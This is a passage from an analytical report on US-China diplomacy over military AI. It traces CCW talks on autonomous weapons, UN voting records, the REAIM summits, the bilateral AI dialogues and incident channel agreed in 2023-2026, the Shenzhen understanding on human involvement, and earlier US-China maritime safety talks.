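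China and the United States both accepted this text. It counts as a shared statement, the third step on the scale, although it is not binding and many other governments also negotiated it. It is also weaker than many governments wanted. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Magnus Løvold, who covers the talks for the advocacy group Lex International, blamed the United States and Russia for weakening it.

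The next question was whether to negotiate a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who would chair the relevant committee, proposed a draft by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States offered five years of work on non-binding guidelines. Russia preferred to continue discussions.

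The review conference opened on 16 November and stalled the same day when Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Much of the bargaining took place in closed meetings. By Thursday evening, opponents had proposed alternatives to every operative part of Schialer's proposal. Løvold's (2026) *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* reports that on the final night, at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still had states negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both that phrase and "negotiate". By 3.30 a.m. the phrase was gone and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

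The experts now have two years to develop an instrument. The Turkish outlet Anews reported that the experts will also recommend whether to make it a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

China's position has to be inferred from its earlier statements. On 7 September, the Chinese delegate favoured new rules for emerging technologies and hoped for a "commonly acceptable plan of work", according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). The next day China asked for "a mutually acceptable mandate", to be reached through consensus-based negotiations. It meant negotiations about the mandate, and did not say that the mandate should be to negotiate a treaty.

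Other delegations took clearer positions in the same United Nations session. Russia saw no convincing case for further restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to control its own weapons. Austria said that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing. The day before, the United States had said it wanted a new mandate that built on the experts' report, and it had praised the CCW as the best forum. Unlike Russia, China accepted the need for new rules, but it did not join Austria in asking for a negotiating mandate.

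The accounts of the November conference do not show China obstructing the mandate or doing anything to save it. Løvold names Russia and the United States as the states that weakened the text and says nothing about China. The Russian newspaper Kommersant listed Russia, the United States and Israel as opponents of strict limits, and Britain, Turkey, South Korea and Japan as sceptics of binding ones. China appears on neither list.

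The consensus rule lets a government stay quiet while others use their veto. China may have privately disliked the mandate, but it did not need to object because Russia and the United States did. If it wanted the mandate, it seems to have made no visible effort to get it. China could not stay in the background during the test-ban talks, where it was the last state still testing. In Geneva in 2026, campaigners directed their anger at Moscow and Washington instead.

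### What the UN votes reveal

The UN General Assembly adopts non-binding resolutions by majority vote and records how each member voted, so a state cannot rely on another state's veto. Since 2023, its First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted every year on a resolution about autonomous weapons.

| Year | For – against – abstaining | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 164 – 5 – 8 | For | Abstained |
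| 2024 | 161 – 3 – 13 | For | Abstained |
| 2025 | 156 – 5 – 8 | Against | Abstained |
| 2026 | 163 – 5 – 9 | Against | Abstained |

China has not changed its vote on these resolutions in four years, while the United States has gone from supporting them to opposing them. In 2023 and 2024, American officials could fairly present themselves as more cooperative than the Chinese. By 2026 the United States was voting with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, which made China look moderate by comparison.

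In its general statements, China gives two reasons for holding back: the CCW is the right place for the subject, and the timing is not right. In October 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that China supported a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". Mako explains that this means once states agree on what the weapons are and what the rules should cover.

The first reason explains some of the votes better than others. The 2024 resolution set up consultations in New York, outside the CCW, so a government that wanted to protect the CCW had grounds to abstain. But the October 2026 resolution urged the CCW itself to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", so China could no longer object to the forum. The text did not specify a binding instrument, so it fell short of what China says it will eventually support.

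The second reason had also become weaker. Eight weeks before the vote, the expert group had agreed by consensus on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, which was part of what China had been waiting for. States still disagreed about which weapons to prohibit, so Beijing could say that conditions remained immature. But governments normally settle the scope of a ban by negotiating it, and they may never begin if they must agree on the scope first.

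China and the United States have been more willing to support less demanding resolutions. In 2024 both voted for a Dutch and South Korean resolution on AI in the military domain. A 2025 follow-up scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026. But RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear weapons systems. That vote came only a year after the Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons.

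### Summits outside the UN

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which cover all kinds of military AI. At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, China, the United States and more than 50 other countries endorsed a "Call to Action" that mainly encouraged states to keep discussing the subject and to write their own national policies.

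The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action", a non-binding document about military AI in general. The United States endorsed it and China did not. One clause asked states to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, as quoted in GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. Fortune's headline, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), made it sound as though China had rejected a nuclear treaty.

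A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman responded that China had sent a delegation, explained its principles and would remain open and constructive. She did not identify an objection to the text. Two months later Xi endorsed the basic idea alongside Biden, so China probably objected to something else. It may have disliked the Blueprint's wording, because "all actions" could include early warning and planning as well as the decision to launch. Or it may have preferred to make the promise directly to the American president, who would give something in return, rather than at a meeting run by two American allies. The public evidence fits both explanations.

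The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Neither China nor the United States signed its declaration. By the close, 35 of the 85 countries attending had signed, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Others joined later, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45, still well below the more than 60 for Seoul. Israel and Russia did not sign either, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

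The twenty principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. States would also share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security". The document left out the nuclear clause, so China cannot have been objecting to that. Three other nuclear powers, France, Britain and Pakistan, signed it.

Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. China may be one of them, since it signed the vaguest of the three documents and declined the two that followed. Sharing information on oversight would be especially awkward for a military as secretive as the PLA, although the national security exception would have let it withhold almost anything. The same explanation does not work for the United States, which signed the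 Seoul document and refused its successor under a different president. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* attributes the American refusal mainly to Washington's wish to protect its lead. Some delegates also blamed tensions between the United States and Europe for the general reluctance to sign.

### The American declaration

At the Hague summit in 2023, the United States launched its own non-binding text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which China did not join. The United States published a revised version that November, and more than 50 states eventually joined. They said they would review their systems for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems thoroughly and be able to switch off those that behave in unintended ways.

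China would find it hard to oppose much of the declaration's content. The 2021 Chinese paper also calls for human control and for safer, more reliable systems. A more obvious obstacle was that Washington wrote the declaration, invited others to endorse it and gathered its allies around it first. A month before the revised version appeared, Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposes "exclusive groups" in AI. The United States would probably have been no more willing to sign a code for its armed forces that Beijing had drafted.

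The first version of the American declaration asked states to keep human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. Washington removed this from the November 2023 version, though it accepted very similar wording in Seoul the following year. The declaration that China stayed out of in 2023 therefore lacked the commitment that China was most criticized for not backing in 2024.

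### What China's own papers commit it to

China has published a good deal about military AI, usually addressed to all states or to "major countries". Li Song, then its disarmament ambassador, presented the 2021 position paper to the CCW's review conference that December. According to the South China Morning Post, Li said that "countries, especially great powers, should exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems". Li also opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", a phrase Chinese officials usually aim at the United States. In the paper, China asks states to keep weapons under human control and people involved throughout a weapon's life.

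The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 is mostly about civilian technology, but in its passage on armed forces China asks major countries to be prudent and responsible. On 27 November 2025 the government issued a white paper on arms control that restated its position on military AI. A working paper that China (2025) submitted to the CCW has the same date.

That working paper is more specific about mine clearance than about military AI. On mine clearance, China says it has supported more than 40 countries and held nearly 30 training courses. On military AI, the paper lists principles and refers readers to earlier position papers, but does not explain how the PLA tests its systems, which ones need human approval or what China would give up. The three proposals at the end concern national responsibility, consensus and practical cooperation, and the examples are largely about mines.

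The United States opposes a treaty, but its published rules for its own forces are stricter than China's. The Pentagon publishes the directive that its commanders and weapons developers must follow, which identifies the senior officials who must approve some autonomous weapons. China has published principles for the world but no comparable rules for the PLA. Foreign governments can learn from the US directive which procedure to ask about, though it doesn't prove that US forces behave better, since the Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own rules.

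Chinese Defence Minister Dong Jun opened the Xiangshan Forum, Beijing's annual security conference, on 16 September 2026. The Straits Times' *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight* quoted him as telling governments to "actively engage in security dialogues in areas such as artificial intelligence". He asked for risk assessment, shared experience and common rules, and promised more cooperation on equipment with countries that needed it.

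Dong is closer to the armed forces than the diplomats who speak in Geneva, so the speech carries more weight than another foreign ministry paper. But it was a public call, and the newspaper reported no specific offer to Washington. The Pentagon had sent Cynthia Carras, its principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, to Beijing that week, so a suitable official was there to receive an offer.

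### Is the ambiguity deliberate?

Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that China has maintained a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". The definitions support this reading. China can say it favours a treaty, but the five features mean the treaty would hardly affect the PLA. China's condition of maturity has no date and no test that other governments could apply, so no American president could trap Beijing by accepting it, as Clinton did by accepting "zero yield" in the test-ban talks.

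But Beijing's refusals are also evidence that it cares about more than credit. A government interested only in its image should have voted with the 163, since the UN resolutions are not binding and the consensus rule would still have let China block a treaty in the CCW. It should also have signed in Seoul, where the text was voluntary and refusing led to bad headlines around the world. Both refusals suggest that somebody in Beijing thinks such texts could restrict China later.

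The PLA may well object to negotiations, in which case China's diplomats may lack permission to vote for them. China's relations with Russia may matter too, because Russia opposes the resolutions outright. Neither explanation requires an intent to deceive, but other governments get the same vague answers either way.

The CCW's experts must recommend by 2028 whether their instrument should be binding. While the United States and Russia object, China can keep its position ambiguous by calling for consensus. If both ever dropped their objections, China would have to accept a protocol or block one itself.

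## What have Washington and Beijing agreed about military AI?

In bilateral dealings with the United States, Beijing can't rely on Russia to object, so these dealings should be better evidence of what each government wants than anything that happened at the UN. The table lists the seven main official meetings on AI since 2023 and places each on the five-step scale: a public call (1), an official meeting on military AI (2), a shared statement (3), a practical measure in use (4) and a verifiable limit (5).

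| Date | Place | Who met | Result | Step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 November 2023 | Near San Francisco | Biden and Xi | Agreement to hold government talks on AI | 1 |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Diplomats and technology officials | Separate accounts, neither mentioning armed forces | Short of 2 |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi | The same words on nuclear decisions | 3 |
| 14 May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi | Agreement to start a new AI dialogue | 1 |
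| 20–21 September 2026 | New York | Economic officials | American proposal for incident alerts | Short of 2 |
| 24–26 September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi | A dialogue and an incident channel, both for AI in general | 3, and 4 if the channel works |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Two different accounts | 2, if the American account is right |

Neither government has publicly named a military officer as a member of its AI delegation at any of these meetings.

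### Geneva, and why no second round followed

Biden and Xi met in November 2023 at the Filoli estate near San Francisco and agreed to start government talks on AI, as Xinhua reported. They announced no joint pledge to limit military AI, though some newspapers had predicted one. An agreement to hold talks is little more than a joint public call, so it belongs on the first step. At the same meeting they agreed to restart the military talks that Beijing had suspended in 2022. Diplomats took charge of the AI talks and officers of the military ones, and the two have stayed separate since.

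The AI talks took six months to arrange. Yang Tao, head of the North American department of China's foreign ministry, chaired the Geneva meeting with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council. Each government then published its own account. The Chinese account, carried in Taiwan by Commercial Times in *陸美首次AI對話5／14日內瓦舉行*, lists the topics as AI's technological risks, global governance and "other issues" that concerned each side. China wanted the UN to be the main forum, and it objected sternly to American restrictions on its AI industry. The White House account omits that objection and includes an American complaint about the misuse of AI by China and others.

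Officials may have raised military AI privately under "other issues", but neither government published anything showing that they did. The meeting therefore falls short of the second step.

Neither government seems to have explained why there was no second round. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer (2026) blames a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls on advanced chips. Singer adds that a trade of "chips for safety" was not viable in 2024 and should not be pursued now.

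The attendance lists only partly support this. China also sent officials from its science ministry and internet regulator, though they may not have been technical staff. The United States sent officials from the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls, so Chinese officials could reasonably have expected to discuss those controls. The American election mattered too. Biden had only eight months left in office after Geneva, and the Trump administration held no AI talks with China until September 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Either government could have asked for a second round, but there is no public sign that either pressed hard for one.

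### Human control over nuclear decisions

Biden and Xi made the firmest of these commitments in Lima, two months before Biden left office. According to both governments, the leaders affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for prudence and responsibility in developing military AI generally.

This was probably a bigger step for Beijing than for Washington. The United States had already made a similar promise about its own forces in 2022, whereas China doesn't appear to have said anything so specific about AI and its nuclear weapons before. The promise also carried more authority than foreign ministry papers do, because Xi can give the PLA orders.

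But the promise covers only the decision to use the weapons, not software that warns of incoming missiles, ranks targets or drafts a president's options. Allen's false alarm could therefore still lead to war without either government breaking the promise. The Seoul Blueprint had been broader, covering "all actions".

The leaders also did not define "control." If a president has a few minutes to accept or reject a machine's recommendation and no independent way to check it, a human is formally in control, but the recommendation may in effect be the decision. The leaders made no specific commitments about conventional weapons or AI-assisted cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. They did not assign a group of experts to work out the details or set up a way to verify compliance.

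A government that wanted only credit could have agreed to all of this, because few commanders would want to let software launch nuclear weapons. Neither China nor the United States followed up, and in 2025 neither supported the UN resolution on AI in nuclear weapons systems. This record fits that motive equally well for both countries.

### A new start in Beijing

By the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments were also worried about AI companies' models. Singer noted that models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Bessent told CNBC on 14 May that Washington and Beijing would set up a "protocol" on AI, mainly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reports his remarks and the Chinese reply. On 19 May Guo Jiakun,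 a foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed that the two presidents had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence".

Beijing took five days to publicly confirm what Bessent had announced on television, which is a useful comparison for what happened after Shenzhen.

The two rivals can discuss hackers and terrorists more easily than their armed forces, because neither government has to reveal much about its own military to agree that criminals shouldn't have dangerous models. Analysts quoted in the same article thought before the summit that both leaders were also worried about autonomous weapons, but Bessent did not mention these weapons.

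The choice of officials also suggested that the dialogue would not focus on military matters. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which cited Reuters, trade negotiators on both sides were now mainly responsible for coordinating AI, although the two governments had not settled who would attend the dialogue. The Fudan analysts thought this arrangement was practical because the trade teams already met often and had a stable channel, and they expected the dialogue to lean towards trade-related questions such as export controls. In July, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said Beijing was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026).

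The two governments also gave very different accounts of the summit, and neither complained about the other's. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the accounts and concluded that Washington had advertised deals and Beijing a doctrine, both under the label "strategic stability". The wording attached to that label has since become more uniform. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". By September the American version was "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", the same three words that Xi used in Shenzhen. The two governments evidently can align their wording when both want to.

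### The incident channel

The first AI talks of Trump's presidency took place in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator, and their staffs continued on Monday. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent suggested each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a means of communication, far short of a treaty.

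Greer said that the United States had kept export controls on chips out of the discussion. Chinese officials came anyway, which is some evidence that Beijing no longer treats AI talks only as a way to get chips. The evidence is weak because He and Li had plenty of other reasons to attend. The tariff truce was due to expire on 10 November, and AI was one item in a wider trade negotiation.

The two sides also described the talks differently. Li said they had been "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. Xinhua's summary listed AI-related issues alongside trade and investment but did not mention the American proposal. For a few days, outside observers could not tell whether China had accepted it.

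Washington and Beijing have both publicly committed to a communication channel for AI incidents, but neither said that it applied to armed forces. The White House announced the channel at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese foreign ministry published its own one-page statement, and both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

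The arrangement's requirements are still unclear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gave mostly civilian examples. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, imagined an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites in the other country, and Kyle Chan of Brookings imagined an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Neither government has said whether it would have to report a military accident, such as an American targeting system mistaking a Chinese patrol ship for a hostile vessel.

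A second agreement from the same visit looks better suited to that case. The Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, and Xi asked for regular military contacts, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. Officers met to discuss this in early November, and China's published summary of their meeting did not mention AI. The two governments are therefore building one line for AI incidents and another for military crises. A military accident involving AI could belong to either, and neither government has yet assigned it to one.

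Trump made clear that the United States would limit what it offered. He told reporters that it would not be "putting on brakes", and on sharing with China he said "I'm not looking to open it up". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". These remarks could lead a foreign government to doubt Washington's interest in substantive talks, for much the same reasons that Allen doubted Beijing's.

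Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the relationship can support, but that dialogue could still help as a confidence-building measure. That seems about right for the channel. If it worked, it would lower the risk of the two sides misreading each other, but it would not limit any weapon.

### What "super intelligence" means

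The fact sheet's term "super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI of every kind. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a future AI that greatly surpasses people at almost everything. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Because the term covers all AI, an SI incident would presumably include a mishap with ordinary AI software.

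The White House announced that the two countries had agreed to use the new term, "superintelligence". According to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China "respects the phrase used by the US side" but continued to use the term "artificial intelligence". Beijing did not contradict the White House's announcement.

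The name matters little, but the same thing happened in Shenzhen on a more serious subject. An American official announced an agreement, and Beijing published a vaguer statement that a reader could take as consent.

### Did the November session take place?

There is no public account of a separate session of the dialogue. On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that "we have begun that important work by establishing a new dialogue with China", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

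That leaves open what "the next exchange" was supposed to be. If it was the presidents' own meeting, as The Korea Times had guessed in September, it happened on time. But the presidents had about an hour and also had to discuss tariffs, farm exports, Taiwan and Iran, so they can't have spent long on how to test AI models. If the governments meant a session of experts, they have not announced one.

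Officials held the first meeting of a new Board of Trade by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced it six days later, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If AI experts had met in the same weeks, one of the governments would probably have announced that too. They may have met quietly, but that would be odd for a dialogue that both governments had advertised.

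Neither government has publicly named a head of its delegation or announced that military officials will take part. Judging by New York, Bessent leads for the United States and He Lifeng for China, both economic officials. Even Bessent's agenda fits armed forces poorly, because testing "before their release" describes what a company does with a commercial product.

### Three versions of the Shenzhen understanding

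Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, beside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent was in the room and described the result on CNBC the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* has the fullest version of the interview, in which he put the understanding in three ways:

- that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
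- that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

He seems to have treated these as the same, but they would permit quite different conduct. The table shows how each, read plainly, would apply to four invented cases.

| Case | "any military decisions" | "major military actions" | "no major military operation" |
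| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software orders spare parts and nobody checks | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| A drone finds and destroys one radar by itself after launch | Forbidden, unless launching it counts as involvement | Allowed, if one radar is not major | Allowed |
| A general orders an air campaign and software picks every target | Forbidden, unless the general's order is enough | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
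| Software starts a large attack by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The air campaign is the most important case because it is close to what armed forces are building. Under Bessent's last wording, one person's order at the start would satisfy the agreement, however many targets the software chose afterwards. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech outlet Centrum.cz, asks whether approving a whole operation is enough or a commander must confirm each strike, and the administration has not answered.

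Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that such details matter because, without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend. Liao also thinks the PLA wants AI so it can decide faster than its adversaries, which would add to that pressure.

Trump has said that he and Xi did not discuss definitions. If so, the choice between the three wordings is Bessent's, and the presidents agreed at most on a general idea. Trump's own descriptions were even vaguer and did not refer specifically to armed forces. According to Frudd (2026), *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, he spoke of "joint guardrails" at a White House press conference on 20 November and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

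### What China published

The Chinese account doesn't mention military decisions. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which follows Xinhua, Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

Xi had said nearly the same thing at the White House in September, when he called for AI that "is always under human control and serves the well-being of the people". He was talking about AI in general, so the Shenzhen sentence looks more like a standard formula than a record of something new. On a generous reading, Xi's words cover Bessent's because AI in general includes military AI, but they apply equally to chatbots and factory robots.

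VOA noted that no written statement from the meeting contains the military understanding. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. No Chinese official appears to have confirmed or denied Bessent's version.

The two governments had people available to draft a joint text. That same afternoon, Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin and agreed on a declaration, which all three governments published. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, found the versions nearly identical apart from the order of the leaders and countries. The declaration's four points cover nuclear war, UN reform, fuel supplies and the legal immunity of state officials, but not AI.

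The three leaders affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it. The sentence on human control that Xi had accepted in Lima would have fit naturally in this passage, but they did not include it. Trump may have been reluctant to repeat a promise of Biden's, Putin may have objected, or nobody may have suggested it. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) quotes Putin's admission that the declaration set no ambitious goals, so the leaders had little reason to keep commitments out of it.

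### How to read Beijing's silence

Beijing would have no trouble accepting Bessent's understanding in principle. In March, China's defence ministry insisted on human control of weapons, and its spokesman, Jiang Bin, responded to reports about the US military by warning against "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. Jiang's position is in some ways stricter than Bessent's, because AI can heavily influence a decision that a person still makes.

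One explanation is that Xi repeated his usual general line about human control, and Treasury Secretary Bessent, looking for achievements to announce after a trip that had produced few, presented this as an agreement about war. Trump's remark about definitions fits this explanation. So does the American habit of announcing a little more than Beijing confirms, as with the name "super intelligence".

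The other explanation is that Xi did agree, and Chinese officials chose not to publish it. A principle that Beijing announces to the whole world commits it to little, because nobody in particular can hold it to account. If the same principle appeared in a joint statement with the United States, American officials could ask how the PLA was following it. In May, when the subject was only whether to hold talks, Beijing confirmed Bessent's announcement in five days. The comparison suggests that Beijing is more cautious when an announcement involves the armed forces, but it doesn't show which explanation is right, because Beijing would also have said nothing if Xi hadn't agreed.

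Washington has disclosed little more than Beijing. The White House did not answer The Epoch Times when it asked for details of the understanding, and the official who announced it has no authority over any forces. On 30 September, days after Xi's visit, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two Senate bills that Mark Kelly introduced in June to protect human judgement in military AI have not passed. The understanding could still be sincere, since a military can expand its use of autonomous systems while keeping people in charge of major operations. But nothing the administration has published since 20 November would require American commanders to do anything differently.

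The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. If both governments' accounts of that meeting included even one sentence about military AI, the Shenzhen understanding would move from the second step to the third, where the Lima statement has been since 2024.

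## What became of earlier US-China talks on military risks?

While Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, officers from the two armed forces were in Shanghai, halfway through three days of talks about how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other. This series of talks began in 1998. The PLA has turned down American requests to discuss AI, but it has discussed other military dangers with the Pentagon for decades. The history of those discussions gives some idea of when Beijing agrees to talk, whether it keeps talking in a crisis, and whether its forces behave differently afterwards.

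### Ships and aircraft

The US and Chinese defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) in Beijing in January 1998. Its text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998), provides for annual meetings of two or three days, led by an admiral or general and held in each country in turn. Specialists study particular subjects in working groups. Both sides must agree on every agenda item and keep the details of the discussions private. A side that can't attend need only give written notice, and either side can leave the agreement with three months' notice.

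The agreement does not specify how close a pilot may fly or require anyone to answer a call. These loose terms probably helped it last, since China could later stay away for 20 months without leaving it. They also make it easy to keep a subject out of the talks. Allen did not name the forum in which the PLA kept AI off the agenda, but under terms like these a single objection would be enough to exclude it.

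The agreement did little good in its first serious test. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans aboard the EP-3 for 11 days. Admiral Dennis Blair, who led American forces in the Pacific, recalled in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* (2026) that a few weeks before the collision he had told the US defence attaché in Beijing to warn the PLA that pilots from Hainan were flying dangerously close to American planes. He never found out whether the warning went any further than the officers who received it.

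When the American flights resumed a couple of months later, the US military kept fighters close by, and Blair found Chinese flying "immediately much better". He thought the collision had shown Chinese leaders how much trouble a junior pilot could cause them. The escorts may have helped too. Blair did not credit the consultative agreement for the improvement, and South China Morning Post's *Xi-Biden talks help restore US-China defence dialogues* says the collision made the agreement's limits clear.

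The two governments added rules in 2014. Xi had suggested confidence-building measures to Obama the year before, according to Erickson's *When Eagle Meets Dragon*. The National Interest's *MOUs* recounts that a Chinese fighter's dangerous pass at an American P-8 patrol aircraft then made Washington keener to have results before a November summit. Officers from both sides held five week-long meetings in eight weeks and produced two memoranda, one on notifying each other of major military activities and another on safe behaviour when ships and aircraft meet. The second, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014), relies on international rules that both countries had already accepted, such as the 1972 regulations for preventing collisions at sea.

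The rules are not binding. A 2015 annex on encounters between aircraft applies "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". It also asks crews to refrain from uncivil language and unfriendly gestures, which The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) presents as rather funny.

### Did the rules change how pilots flew?

The United States counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of its aircraft in the region between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade, according to a Pentagon report quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *U.S. Focuses on Deterrence as China Raises Stakes in Indo-Pacific*. The 2014 rules applied throughout those two years, and China did not suspend the consultative meetings until August 2022, so neither prevented the increase.

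The intercepts then stopped, at least around American forces. Defense News' *US restarts third set of military-to-military talks with China* (2024) dates the change to November 2023, the month of the Biden-Xi summit. The consultative meetings resumed only in April 2024, so they can't have caused it. The dates fit better with Xi deciding to calm relations and the PLA following.

Publicity may also have contributed, because the Pentagon had released pictures and videos of the intercepts in October. The two events came within weeks of each other, so it is hard to separate their effects.

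These counts also come only from the American side. Beijing regards many of the US flights as hostile reconnaissance and does not accept that its pilots are to blame. China's restraint was limited too, since its coast guard kept harassing Philippine vessels in the South China Sea.

The meetings are practical. In April 2024 each side sent 18 people to Hawaii to present and discuss cases in which it thought the other had acted dangerously. Defense News compared the session to traffic school. The two sides met again in April and November 2025, a year of trade disputes, according to The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*.

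The officers met twice in 2026. In Hawaii on 28 and 29 May, they reviewed how both sides had followed the 2014 rules since the previous year's meeting. In Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, they reviewed the whole year, discussed improvements and chose topics for the 2027 working group, as Global Times (2026) reported from a PLA Navy release. The published summaries of both sessions don't mention AI or indicate whether uncrewed aircraft were discussed.

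Besides any gain in safety, these sessions give Beijing a regular chance to object to American patrols in front of the officers who carry them out. Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026) reports that the PLA Navy repeated its opposition to American "close-in reconnaissance" after the May meeting. Few people outside the two militaries follow these meetings, so winning credit with foreign governments is probably not why PLA officers keep attending.

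### Calls that went unanswered

On the day of the 2001 collision, the American ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, tried to reach the Chinese foreign ministry, but it was not taking calls. The ministry called him at about nine in the evening. Prueher thought Chinese officials wanted to agree on a plan before they spoke to anyone.

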